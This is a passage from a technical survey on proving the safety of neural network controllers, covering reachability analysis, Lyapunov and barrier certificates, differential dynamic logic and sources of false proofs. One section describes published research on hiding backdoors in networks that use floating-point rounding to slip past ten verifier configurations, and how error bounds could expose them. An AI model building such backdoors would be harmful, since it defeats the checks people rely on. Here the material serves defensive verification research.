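This left 3,868 cells undecided after the equivalent of 374 hours on one graphics processor. The sharp rise between two and three steps suggests that a fourth step would settle many more cells. Here the size of network that the verifier can handle directly limits the closed-loop proof, so a more scalable verifier would raise that limit, and faster hardware might too.

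CLIPPER's follow-up mostly avoided analyzing the network. The controller can never output less than zero braking, and drag slows the car even without braking. If the car would stop in time without braking, its cell is safe whatever the network outputs. This calculation takes microseconds and settled 1,105 of the undecided cells.

CLIPPER's network analysis settled 44 cells with concrete steps and nine with symbolic ones, but only 11 of these were new, raising the total from 1,105 to 1,116. The image experiments took 120 hours on a graphics processor far more powerful than the one used for the other problems. In the cells still undecided, safety probably depends on when and how hard the network brakes, so these are the cells where the user most needs the network analysis.

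### Number of steps

Cart-pole has the longest horizon in the competition, at 500 steps, and also requires high precision. The cart starts anywhere within 0.1 of the centre and must stay within 0.001 of it from the eighth second on.

A simple model shows why long horizons separate the tools so sharply. Suppose each step adds an error ε to the computed set and multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ:

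e(k+1) = ρ · e(k) + ε.

If each step multiplies the accumulated error by ρ and adds a new error ε, the total levels off near 100ε for ρ = 0.99 but reaches about 14,400ε after 500 steps for ρ = 1.01. With ε = 0.00001, these totals are about 0.001 and 0.14.

In the model, halving ε halves the final error, but lowering ρ from 1.01 to 0.99 reduces it by a factor of more than 140. Bounds that link the control input to the state can lower ρ, and a tighter output range mostly lowers ε.

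CORA proves the cart-pole specification only for an initial set with each interval shortened to 40% of its length. This smaller box contains 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the full set would take three such boxes along each of the four variables, or 81 runs. At 227 seconds per run, the proof would take about five hours if CORA could handle every box as well as the central one, though boxes further from the centre may be harder. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown".

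A statistical method can avoid the build-up of error altogether. GoTube, which took part in ARCH-COMP in 2024, solves optimisation problems over simulated runs to find a tube that contains all runs with a chosen confidence. Its developers state in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, that it does not pass enclosure errors from one time step to the next and can therefore handle problems such as cart-pole over long horizons. However, its guarantee is probabilistic rather than a proof, and it has no separate network verifier to swap for another.

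### Control rate

Raising the control rate adds steps without lengthening the horizon in seconds. Some errors do not grow as a result. If the network's bounds are too wide by a fixed amount, that error has less time to act in each shorter period, so its total over one second stays about the same. Other errors, such as those from rounding a set to whole grid cells, occur once per step however short the step is.

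ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured this on an aircraft that taxis along a runway using camera images. The state is the sideways distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. With a speed of 5 m/s and 5 m between the front and rear wheels, the equations are

p′ = 5 sin θ and θ′ = tan φ,

where φ is the steering angle. An image generator and a network that estimates p and θ from its images together form a ReLU network with seven layers. A fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

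The analysis divides the states into 128 × 128 cells and finds which cells the aircraft can move to from each one. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then worked backwards from the states where the aircraft leaves the runway and counted the cells that can never lead there.

| Control rate | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

At a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts 87 cm sideways in a second but about 9 mm in a hundredth of a second. If any part of the computed set crosses a cell boundary during a period, the analysis adds the whole neighbouring cell, even if the set crosses by only a few millimetres. At 100 Hz this can happen a hundred times per second, so the computed set can spread across the runway while the real aircraft hardly moves.

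For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear model plus an error interval. They simulated runs from the cell to estimate the region the aircraft might cross, enlarged that region as a precaution, and fitted the linear model to the network's outputs there. CORA then computed the continuous motion over a longer time step. If the computed motion left the region, they enlarged the region and repeated the calculation. The analysis rounds to cells once per time step, however often the controller acts.

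The linear model also preserves the relation between state and steering angle, whereas the analyses at fixed rates used only bounds on the network's output. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, and the zero at 100 Hz is a limit of the analysis used at that rate. A method that links many control steps without rounding might do better at the same rate.

Changing the network verifier would not by itself remove the repeated rounding, but the continuous method depends heavily on the verifier for soundness. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues took the error intervals from sampled outputs, so a verifier still has to prove that the network's output stays within the error interval around the linear model in every cell. They tried α,β-CROWN and nnenum, another verifier for ReLU networks, but neither could prove or refute this for about 80% of the cells. Most α,β-CROWN queries timed out even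 with a 12-hour limit, and nnenum mostly stopped with errors.

A few of the queries that finished produced counterexamples, which exceeded the allowed interval by around 5%. Enlarging every interval by 10% reduced the verified share only from 84% to 83%, but the verifiers still left most cells undecided. The 84% therefore depends on linear models that remain unproved for most of the runway.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect that the form of the condition caused the trouble. Verifiers usually check a condition on the output alone, but this one compares the output with a linear function of the input. To express it for α,β-CROWN, they had to add connections that carry the input past all seven layers to the output. They tested the 2024 versions of the tools, and a verifier that handles such conditions well could turn the result for continuous control into a proof without changing the plant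 analysis.

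## Can a network verifier help prove safety for all time?

A reachability tool computes one set of states per control step, so a proof over 50 steps doesn't cover the 51st. The exception is when the computed set at some step fits inside the initial set. Every later state then lies in a set the tool has already checked, so the proof holds for all time. But computed sets often grow even when the true ones shrink, and many controllers never bring every run back into the initial set.

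A certificate removes the need to compute the sequence of sets. It is a function of the state that satisfies an inequality over a whole region, and the inequality involves only the current state and what happens next. Once a verifier has proved the inequality for every state in the region, the same argument applies after each step, however long the system runs.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

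A Lyapunov function V measures how far the closed loop is from an equilibrium x*, a state at which it stays put. V behaves like a store of energy that runs down. In discrete time it must satisfy

V(x*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state,

V(f(x, N(x))) − V(x) < 0 at every state except x*.

If no run can leave the region where these conditions hold, every run that starts there converges to x*. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states whose runs converge to x*. In the running example, the next state is 0.5x, and V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because its change at each step, 0.25x² − x², is negative for every x except 0.

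A barrier function h proves safety without convergence. It is zero or positive on a set that contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, and negative outside that set. For continuous-time plants, Li and colleagues require

h′ ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0,

where h′ is the rate of change of h along the motion and α is a positive constant. At the edge of the set h is zero, so h′ cannot be negative and no run crosses the edge. A control barrier function has to meet a weaker condition, that some allowed control input satisfies the inequality. This proves that a safe input exists at each state, but not that the network chooses it.

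### Checking the inequality with linear bounds

The left side of the decrease condition is a function of the state, so a tool can write it as one computation graph. The controller computes the control input from the state, the dynamics compute the new state from both, and the graph subtracts V at the old state from V at the new one. For the pendulum, the graph would contain one copy of the controller and one sine, compared with 20 of each when a tool unrolls the whole horizon. In continuous time, the condition involves the gradient of V, which auto_LiRPA computes by adding nodes to the graph that apply the chain rule.

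The verifier bounds this graph over a box and splits the box where the bound is too loose. Take the running example with V(x) = x² and the cell from 0.5 to 1, where both of the controller's neurons are stable. A chord bounds V at the new state from above, and a tangent bounds V at the old state from below:

0.25x² ≤ 0.375x − 0.125 and x² ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625.

The change in V is therefore at most −1.125x + 0.4375. The largest value of this bound on the cell is −0.125, so V decreases throughout the cell. Bounding the two terms separately would not prove this, because 0.25x² can be as large as 0.25 and x² as small as 0.25.

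The analysis covers only one step, so there is no wrapping effect. The difficulty is that a certificate has to hold everywhere the system might go, which is a larger region than the small initial set a reachability tool starts from.

### From a box to a region that runs cannot leave

The verifier works on a box, but a run can leave a box even while V decreases. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore certify only the part S of a box B where V(x) is below some level ρ. They check that every state in B meets at least one of two conditions:

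- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside S;
- V(f(x, N(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state is in B.

The small positive constant κ sets how fast V must fall. A run that starts in S stays in B and keeps V below ρ, so it never leaves S. The verifier can drop a cell as soon as its bounds prove either condition. A bisection search finds the largest ρ for which the check succeeds.

Earlier methods required V to decrease over the whole box and then took the largest level set of V that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a point that moves a tenth of the way to the origin at each step. If V is the squared distance from the origin and the box is a square, the earlier methods certify only the largest disc inside the square, which is 79% of its area. The new condition certifies the whole square. The change mattered more for the 2D quadrotor, a drone moving in a vertical plane. Under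 the older condition, a gradient search found violations throughout training, so there was no certificate to verify.

The same approach covers bounded disturbances, which become extra inputs to the graph. Li and colleagues show that runs stay in S if a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step and ν/κ is at most ρ.

### Trouble near the equilibrium

The change in V is zero at the equilibrium x*, and the decrease is tiny close to it. A verifier therefore cannot prove a strict decrease on any cell that contains x*, and even a small bounding error prevents a proof on nearby cells.

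In the running example, if we split the range from 0 to 1 in half, the verifier can settle the cell from 0.5 to 1 but not the cell from 0 to 0.5. Halving the unsettled cell again leaves the half next to 0 unsettled, however many times we repeat the split. On a cell from 0 to w, the bounds above allow V to rise by 0.25w².

One remedy is to accept a cell if its bound is below a small tolerance, which Li and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶ in their worked example. With that tolerance, the splitting in the running example ends after nine halvings on each side of zero. The guarantee becomes slightly weaker. If V(f(x, N(x))) is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.1, V is certain to approach 10⁻⁵ or less, but it may not approach zero.

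Careful splitting can make the tolerance unnecessary when V is piecewise linear. If V(x) = |x| and the cut falls exactly at zero, every neuron is stable on each side and linear bounds give the exact change in V, −0.5|x|. Two cells are then enough to prove V(f(x, N(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for κ up to 0.5. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium.

For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small set around x* where V is below a level c₁. The verifier proves that V decreases wherever its value is between c₁ and a higher level c₂, and checks that the motion does not point out of the box wherever the region touches the box's sides. Every run from the larger set then enters the smaller one in finite time and stays there. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also leaves out a set. Its branch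 and bound checks the rest using first-order and higher-order bounds, which take slightly longer to compute per cell than zeroth-order bounds but eliminate many more cells.

A separate calculation can cover the missing region near the equilibrium x*. In *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, Liu (2026) takes a function known to be a valid Lyapunov function near x* and multiplies it by a positive network correction that equals one at x*. Close enough to x*, the known function's decrease outweighs any increase the correction causes. An explicit bound proves this inside a small ball, and a solver such as dReal checks the shell around it. When the linearised system is stable, the usual quadratic Lyapunov function can serve as the known function. The method also covers some systems whose linear part vanishes, such as x′ = −x³.

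Barrier functions avoid the problem at an equilibrium inside the safe set. The rate h′ is zero there and −αh is negative, so the inequality holds with a margin.

### Which solver checks certificates best?

Four kinds of solver can check such inequalities, and they differ first in which functions they accept.

The SMT solver dReal accepts sines, exponentials and tanh directly, up to a numerical tolerance. Yang and colleagues write that SMT solvers reach their limits when the controller, dynamics and Lyapunov function together form a complicated expression. They cite a 2019 SMT-based approach that had trouble with more than two state variables.

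**Mixed-integer programs.** As in reachability analysis, these need a curved plant to be enclosed or approximated by linear pieces first.

**Sum-of-squares methods** prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². They need polynomial dynamics and a polynomial certificate, which rules out ReLU networks and clipped sensor readings in their usual form. Some stable systems have no polynomial certificate. For example, no polynomial is a Lyapunov function over the whole plane for the system x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂.

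**α,β-CROWN** accepts any graph built from its supported operations. Li and colleagues added an interface that runs existing dReal scripts after a change to the import line. They describe their tool as much more scalable than dReal but publish no timings to support this.

Measured comparisons are rare. Yang and colleagues took controllers and Lyapunov functions that an earlier method, DITL, had trained, and timed α,β-CROWN against DITL's own mixed-integer verification:

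| System (state variables) | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking (2) | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | 129 s | 448 s |
| PVTOL aircraft (6) | 217 s | 1,935 s |

Most of α,β-CROWN's time on the pendulum is start-up time. Its advantage grows with the number of state variables, but α,β-CROWN also used the newer condition with the level ρ, so the solver is not the only difference.

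The last row does not prove stability, because DITL's code left out too many states. It was meant to skip only states with all six coordinates within 0.1 of zero, but it skipped every state with at least one coordinate in that range. In a box where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, this leaves out 47% of the volume, including everything around the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues used the same reduced region to keep the timing comparison fair. After DITL's developers corrected the code, it could no longer train a successful model for this aircraft.

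*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) argues that α,β-CROWN loses precision because it relaxes V and the dynamics together over wide cells. Its tool requires V to be a ReLU network and lists every region in which V is affine. Within each region, V is positive if it is positive at the corners, and its gradient is constant. Only the dynamics remain nonlinear, and branch and bound handles those without a piecewise linear approximation. In one example with eight neurons, the tool found 16 regions and violations in ten of them. These violations then served as new training data.

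Yarbrough and colleagues report listing regions over 150 times faster than competing tools, though that figure doesn't cover the rest of the proof. They also prove that checking a piecewise linear Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so it has the same exponential worst case as other exact checks on ReLU networks. Their theory assumes smooth closed-loop dynamics, a condition that tanh controllers can meet but ReLU controllers generally do not.

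### Training with the verifier in the loop

Designers usually train V and the controller together. The common method is to search for states that violate the conditions, add them to the training data and repeat. Yang and colleagues find these states with gradient steps and run the verifier only at the end. This can produce a network with no violations that anyone can find but with bounds that are still loose, so the verifier has to split the region into an enormous number of cells.

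*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on boxes of states as well as single states. For each box, linear bounds give an upper limit on the violation of the condition. This limit is differentiable, so gradient steps can lower it by adjusting the weights. After each pass through the data, the method halves every box that remains unproved, splitting it along the variable that gives the lowest loss. The loss also includes a term that rewards a large certified region, because training could otherwise satisfy the condition by shrinking S to almost nothing.

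For the 2D quadrotor, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million, and simple bounds verified 95.6% of them by the end of training. α,β-CROWN then verified the rest by splitting further. It checks the final network independently, so a mistake in training cannot make the proof unsound.

In the table, "from scratch" means that α,β-CROWN started from the undivided box, and "with boxes" means that it loaded the boxes from training. Region sizes are estimated volumes in each system's units, so only sizes in the same row are comparable. In the output-feedback problems, the controller receives sensor readings instead of the full state. A network estimates the state, and its errors count as extra variables.

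| System (variables) | Yang: time | Yang: region | Shi: from scratch | Shi: with boxes | Shi: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque (2) | 33 s | 239 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Path tracking, large torque (2) | 39 s | 18.3 | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, output feedback (4) | 94 s | 6.3 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Cart-pole (4) | – | – | 68 s | 2.7 s | 1.35 |
| PVTOL aircraft (6) | – | – | 109 s | 16 s | 47 |
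| 2D quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 144 s | 49 s | 54 |
| 2D quadrotor, output feedback (8) | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the last two rows, Shi and colleagues report verification that is 80 and 11 times faster, with regions 16 and 164 times larger. Both speedups depend on loading the boxes, which moves part of the verifier's work into training. When verification started from scratch, it was still about 27 times faster for the six-variable quadrotor, but it timed out for the eight-variable one. Li and colleagues give a smaller factor of five for the 2D quadrotor.

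Training also took longer. Training and verification together took 1.51 hours for the six-variable quadrotor, compared with 1.24 hours for the method of Yang and colleagues, but for the eight-variable version the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. The regions also grew less in width than in volume. If the growth is even, a region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is only 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

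The networks in these experiments are tiny. The controllers have eight neurons per hidden layer, and V is a plain quadratic function for every system with four or more variables. The verifier still visited 2.7 billion cells for the eight-variable quadrotor, at nearly a million per second. It split only state variables, so the number of variables probably limits this approach more than the network does.

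### A proved set of safe actions

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal logic for proving facts about systems that mix computer programs with differential equations. Engineers can use it to prove that a control envelope is safe for unlimited time. The envelope lists the actions allowed in each state without choosing between them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method for transferring such a proof to a neural network.

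Their running example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. A simplified version shows the principle. Let p be the gap and v the closing speed, and suppose the car can brake at a rate B. It can avoid a crash as long as p > v²/(2B), the distance it needs to stop closing. If the controller picks an acceleration a and keeps it for T seconds, the car must still have enough room afterwards. While the car is still closing, this means

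p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

With B = 5 m/s², T = 0.5 s, a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the rule allows an acceleration of 4 m/s², which needs 19.9 m, but not 5 m/s², which needs 21.25 m. Any action that satisfies the rule leaves the car able to brake in time, so by induction a car that always follows the rule never crashes.

The condition p > v²/(2B) is an invariant, meaning it stays true after every allowed action. VerSAILLE starts with a proved envelope and its invariant, and uses an existing tool, ModelPlex, to turn the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the chosen action. The remaining task is to prove that the network's output satisfies this formula at every state that satisfies the invariant. This is an open-loop query with no equations of motion. If it succeeds, the envelope allows every action the network takes, so the dL proof applies to the network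 too.

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, but the inequality above contains squares and products. Mosaic, the second part of the work by Teuber and colleagues, closes this gap in three steps:

1. It approximates the polynomial constraints with linear ones and breaks the formula, which may mix "and" and "or" freely, into simple queries.
2. It passes these queries to an existing verifier that is complete for linear constraints.
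3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is affine. It then reasons exactly about the original polynomials there, which separates real violations from those caused by the approximation.

Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks. This is consistent with the result that no method is complete for closed loops over unlimited time, because the human or tool that supplied the invariant has already solved the unlimited-time part of the problem. A counterexample from Mosaic proves that the network breaks the envelope's rule, which may or may not lead to a crash.

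Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic for ReLU networks in the tool N³V and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X for the envelope proofs. They tested the approach on adaptive cruise control, vertical collision avoidance for aircraft and steering under uncertainty. For the aircraft networks, N³V proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. In the unsafe scenarios, it listed every region with a counterexample. A designer can use these regions to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over. They report that approximation errors prevented closed-loop reachability tools from giving guarantees for unlimited time on these problems. VerSAILLE's theory also covers sigmoid and tanh networks, but Mosaic does not.

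### What these proofs demand

A reachability tool needs only a controller, a plant model, an initial set and a horizon. A Lyapunov proof also needs a suitable Lyapunov function V, and failing to find one does not show whether the loop is safe. The controller must hold the system exactly at the equilibrium, which Yang and colleagues ensure by shifting the network's output. The method determines the certified region, so the region may not include all the starting states the user cares about. In most published successes, the designers could train the controller and V together, but if the controller is already finished, they can only search for V.

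Proving convergence also does not cover every specification. Some specifications set a deadline, such as the competition's requirement that the pendulum be within 1 radian of upright after half a second. The constant κ limits how long convergence can take, since κ = 0.1 guarantees that V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. However, the guaranteed rate is often slower than the real motion, so it may not be enough to prove that the system meets the deadline. Proving that the system avoids an obstacle on the way requires a barrier function or a certified region that excludes the obstacle.

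The dL route does not need an equilibrium or special training, but someone has to design an envelope and prove it safe. This is practical where control engineers have already done so, as for aircraft collision avoidance and cruise control. The network must then follow the envelope at every state in the invariant, including states that the closed loop never reaches. A safe controller that does not follow the envelope will fail the check, although a reachability tool might prove it safe over a fixed horizon.

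## What can make a "verified" verdict wrong?

A "verified" verdict can be wrong about the real machine for two reasons. The proof may be correct but rely on equations that don't accurately describe the machine, or the proof may be wrong because of an error in the software that produced it. Switching to a different network verifier can only help with software errors.

### One step of the pendulum

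Suppose the pendulum starts a control period at θ = 1.175 and ω = 0.2, and the controller holds the torque at −0.5. The initial angular acceleration is 2 sin 1.175 − 4 = −2.155.

| After 0.05 seconds | Forward Euler | Exact motion |
|---|---|---|
| Angle θ | 1.1850 | 1.1823 |
| Angular velocity ω | 0.0923 | 0.0924 |

With forward Euler, the torque affects the angle too late, so the computed angle is 0.0027 too high. The comparison of tools showed that errors of this size can reverse the verdict for the pendulum over ten steps.

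Here the error causes a false alarm, but with no torque it could cause a false proof. Gravity would then accelerate the ball away from upright, and the true angle after one step would be 1.1873, while forward Euler would still give 1.1850. A discrete-time tool could prove that θ stays below 1.186 in its model, even though the real pendulum would exceed that limit.

An error bound closes this gap. By Taylor's theorem, the error in one Euler step of length h is at most (h²/2) · max|θ″| for the angle and (h²/2) · max|θ‴| for the angular velocity. Since the torque is constant during the step, θ‴ = 2ω cos θ. If the torque stays within ±0.5 and ω within ±1, the errors are at most 0.0075 for the angle and 0.0025 for the velocity. If a tool widens its computed set by these amounts at every step, its proof holds for the continuous pendulum at the sampling instants. Between two samples, the angle can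 exceed the larger of its values at those samples by at most 0.0019.

CLIPPER already has a place for such an allowance. Akinwande and colleagues define the next state as

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε) · h,

where F is the plant's rate of change without control, the matrix B describes the effect of the control input, and ε is a bounded disturbance. Their soundness result covers this discrete system, so a user could include the Euler error by letting ε range over ±0.15 for the angle and ±0.05 for the velocity. But the angle allowance alone would add up to 0.075 radians over ten steps, probably too much for the pendulum proof to succeed.

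A more accurate discrete model needs a smaller allowance:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + 0.05 ω(k) + 0.00125 · (2 sin θ(k) + 8u(k)).

The extra term uses only the sine and the torque, which the tool has to bound anyway. It cuts the angle's error bound from 0.0075 to about 0.00004, but the velocity still needs its allowance of 0.0025.

### Sampled and continuous control

In the 2026 competition, immrax refuted the pendulum's specification while the three sample-and-hold tools proved it, because immrax modelled the controller's timing differently. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run under continuous control that starts from θ = 1.175 and ω = 0.2 and misses the half-second deadline. All four verdicts can be correct for the models the tools used.

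A held torque is on average 0.025 seconds out of date. While the ball is returning towards upright, this means the torque was computed from a larger angle than the current one. If the controller pushes harder at larger angles, holding the torque gives a slightly stronger push, which may be enough to meet the deadline.

A network on a digital processor runs at a finite rate, so a sample-and-hold model is usually closer to the hardware than a continuous control model, although ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues call continuous control the most accurate possible model. Both models assume that a new output takes effect immediately. If the network takes 5 milliseconds to evaluate, the proof needs to include that delay.

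Tools can also simplify other parts of a problem. In the competition's aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory, and the specification covers every choice. Verifying only the middle acceleration therefore doesn't prove the specification. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA verifies the case where the pilot always picks the middle acceleration but finds a violation when the pilot always picks the worst one.

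Even the published verdict may be unclear. For attitude control, the competition's results table lists immrax's verdict as falsified, but the accompanying text says immrax verified the benchmark. A reader would have to rerun the published code to find out which is right.

### How rounding can defeat a network proof

Most verifiers prove facts about exact real-number arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in single precision, 53 in double). Because of this rounding, a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many terms in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs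 they process together. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different machines, and a property proved for exact arithmetic may not hold on all of them.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to find false proofs. They ran MIPVerify on image classifiers to prove that small changes to an image could not alter the network's decision. They then dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, found the changed image that came closest to altering the decision, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel. They tested 64 images on each of five implementations and found real violations in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation that computes convolutions by the Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, failed in half of its 64 cases.

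CROWN could not prove the property for any of the dimmed images, because its loose bounds need a larger margin than these images had. Jia and Rinard had to design a special network to make it return a false proof. Verifiers typically merge layers whose ReLUs are always on. This is exact in real arithmetic, but the merged layers round differently from the original network, and the special network exploits this difference.

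In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One added neuron computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result depends on rounding and switches the rest of the network between normal and harmful behaviour. With one such backdoor, the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one floating-point precision and 0.11% in the other. The team tested ten verifier configurations, including MIPVerify and three versions of β-CROWN, and all ten missed this backdoor. All ten also missed the hardest of three other backdoors that depend on the order of addition, although that one never activated in the eight environments the team tried.

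A designer who trains a controller is unlikely to produce such a neuron by accident, so the result matters most when the network comes from a supplier the user does not trust. It also shows that careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough, because the verifier may add the terms in a different order from the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic covers the deployed network's output if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Matching all three may be practical for a small controller on one fixed processor.

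They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. But a verifier doesn't have to find it. A classical bound says that adding n terms in single precision, in any order, gives an error of at most about

n · 2⁻²⁴ · (the sum of the terms' absolute values).

The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, adds a huge number, then subtracts it. The exact answer is 512, but some orders of addition give 0. If the huge number is 2²⁴, the bound allows an error of about 1,028, so a verifier that used the bound would include 0 in its range of possible results and could detect the backdoor.

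A neuron in the pendulum's controller adds at most 26 terms, so its rounding error is at most about 1.6 millionths of the sum of the terms' absolute values. For ordinary weights, this is normally far below the Euler error. The bound assumes plain multiplication and addition in a known precision, so Winograd convolutions or lower-precision chips need separate bounds.

### Solvers, file formats and bugs

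Mixed-integer solvers accept constraints that almost hold and binary variables that are almost 0 or 1. In the ReLU constraint y ≤ h·δ, where δ is the binary variable, δ = 0.00001 and h = 1,000 let a neuron that should be off output 0.01. This adds impossible runs, which can cause false alarms. Rounding can cause a false proof if it makes the solver discard a branch that contains a violation. When computing reachable sets, the solver stops once its best solution and its proven bound nearly agree. A tool should use the proven bound as the edge of the set, because using the best solution makes the set slightly too small.

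Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can design a network to trigger numerical errors in the solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it fooled MIPVerify but not the double-precision versions of β-CROWN, which do not rely on such a solver.

Converting a network between file formats can change the controller. The competition supplies its networks in several formats, but some of the scaling is done outside them. For the unicycle, users must subtract 20 from each output, and for the ReLU version of TORA they must subtract 10. A tool that omits this step analyses a different controller. Comparing the original and converted controllers on a few thousand random states would quickly expose such a mistake, but it would not catch every rounding difference.

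Ordinary bugs can cause larger errors than rounding, as with the DITL code that skipped the region around the equilibrium. More capable tools also contain more code that can go wrong. For example, Ladner and colleagues list seven published methods and libraries that α,β-CROWN builds on.

### Rounding outwards

A tool can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal places, 0.12345 becomes 0.123 as a lower bound and 0.124 as an upper bound. It must do this throughout the calculation, including when it computes neuron ranges for a mixed-integer program. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact rational arithmetic, which the deployed network would also have to use.

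Alternatively, the tool can compute normally and then add the classical error bound. This requires a second matrix product with absolute values, so it roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to evaluate a layer.

Designers can also change the network's arithmetic. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the steps are large enough, the hardware can remove the error by rounding each result to the nearest allowed value. But there is much less research on training and verifying these quantised networks than ordinary ones. Designers can also force every machine to add in the same order. According to *TAO* (2025), software libraries that do this noticeably reduce performance and take considerable engineering work.

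More recent research, such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), directly addresses the arithmetic that deployed networks use. That paper cites a mixed-integer method for floating-point networks.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

A verifier can write down the reason for its verdict so that a smaller program can check it. For example, the earlier proof that u = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.6 splits on the sign of x. Let y be the output of the second neuron.

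- If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0. Since y ≥ 0, u is at most 0.
- If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x. Adding the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2y ≥ x − 0.5, so u = x − 2y is at most 0.5.

The proof consists of the split and the weights for combining the constraints, both 1 in the second case. Without doing any search, a checker confirms that the cases cover every x, that the weights are not negative, and that the weighted constraints imply the claimed bound. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the same kind of check for linear bounds in general.

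*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such proofs to Marabou. On 180 queries about ACAS Xu networks, Marabou proved 113 properties, and writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The proofs had over 1.46 million final cases, of which 77 failed the check. The SMT solver cvc5, which uses more reliable arithmetic, confirmed Marabou's verdict on all 77, taking under 20 seconds for each, so only the proofs were faulty.

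Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's bound-tightening steps, and their proofs do not cover its preprocessing. The method supports only piecewise linear activations, which excludes sigmoid and tanh controllers. Proofs can also become very large because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

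The proof checker can also have errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker for the same proofs, written in the theorem prover Imandra.

In a closed loop, a checked network proof covers only the controller's bounds. The user still has to trust the plant analysis and the code that passes sets between it and the network verifier. If one mixed-integer problem represents the whole loop, as in OVERT, a proof could cover all the steps together, but the enclosure of the sine would need a separate check.

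### Running a second tool

A second tool can reveal a bug without any change to the first, but it requires another analysis. Both tools must use the same plant model and control timing, or they may disagree even when neither has a bug, as on the pendulum. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the tools share code. CROWN-Reach and CLIPPER both use auto_LiRPA, so an error in that library could affect both. Even separate programs can miss the same errors, as happened with the ten configurations that missed the same backdoors.

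Comparing two tools' computed sets at every step is more informative than comparing their verdicts. Two sound tools can return sets of different sizes, but the sets must overlap because both contain the true states. A single tool can be checked against simulated runs. If a run leaves the computed set by more than the simulation error, the analysis contains a mistake, even if the final verdict is right.

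### What carries over to a new verifier

| Safeguard | After the network verifier is exchanged |
|---|---|
| Allowance for the Euler error | Still valid for the same plant, control period and limits on state and torque |
| Allowance for rounding in the deployed controller | Still valid for the same network and hardware |
| Simulated runs | Reusable as a test of the new sets |
| Comparison of converted networks | Must be repeated if the file format or import code changes |
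| Outward rounding in the verifier | Lost unless the new verifier also has it |
| Proof checker | Reusable only if the new verifier writes proofs it can read |

An old proof remains valid for the network and input set it covers. In a closed loop, however, a new verifier may return different control bounds at the first step. That would change the input sets at all later steps, so those steps would need new proofs.

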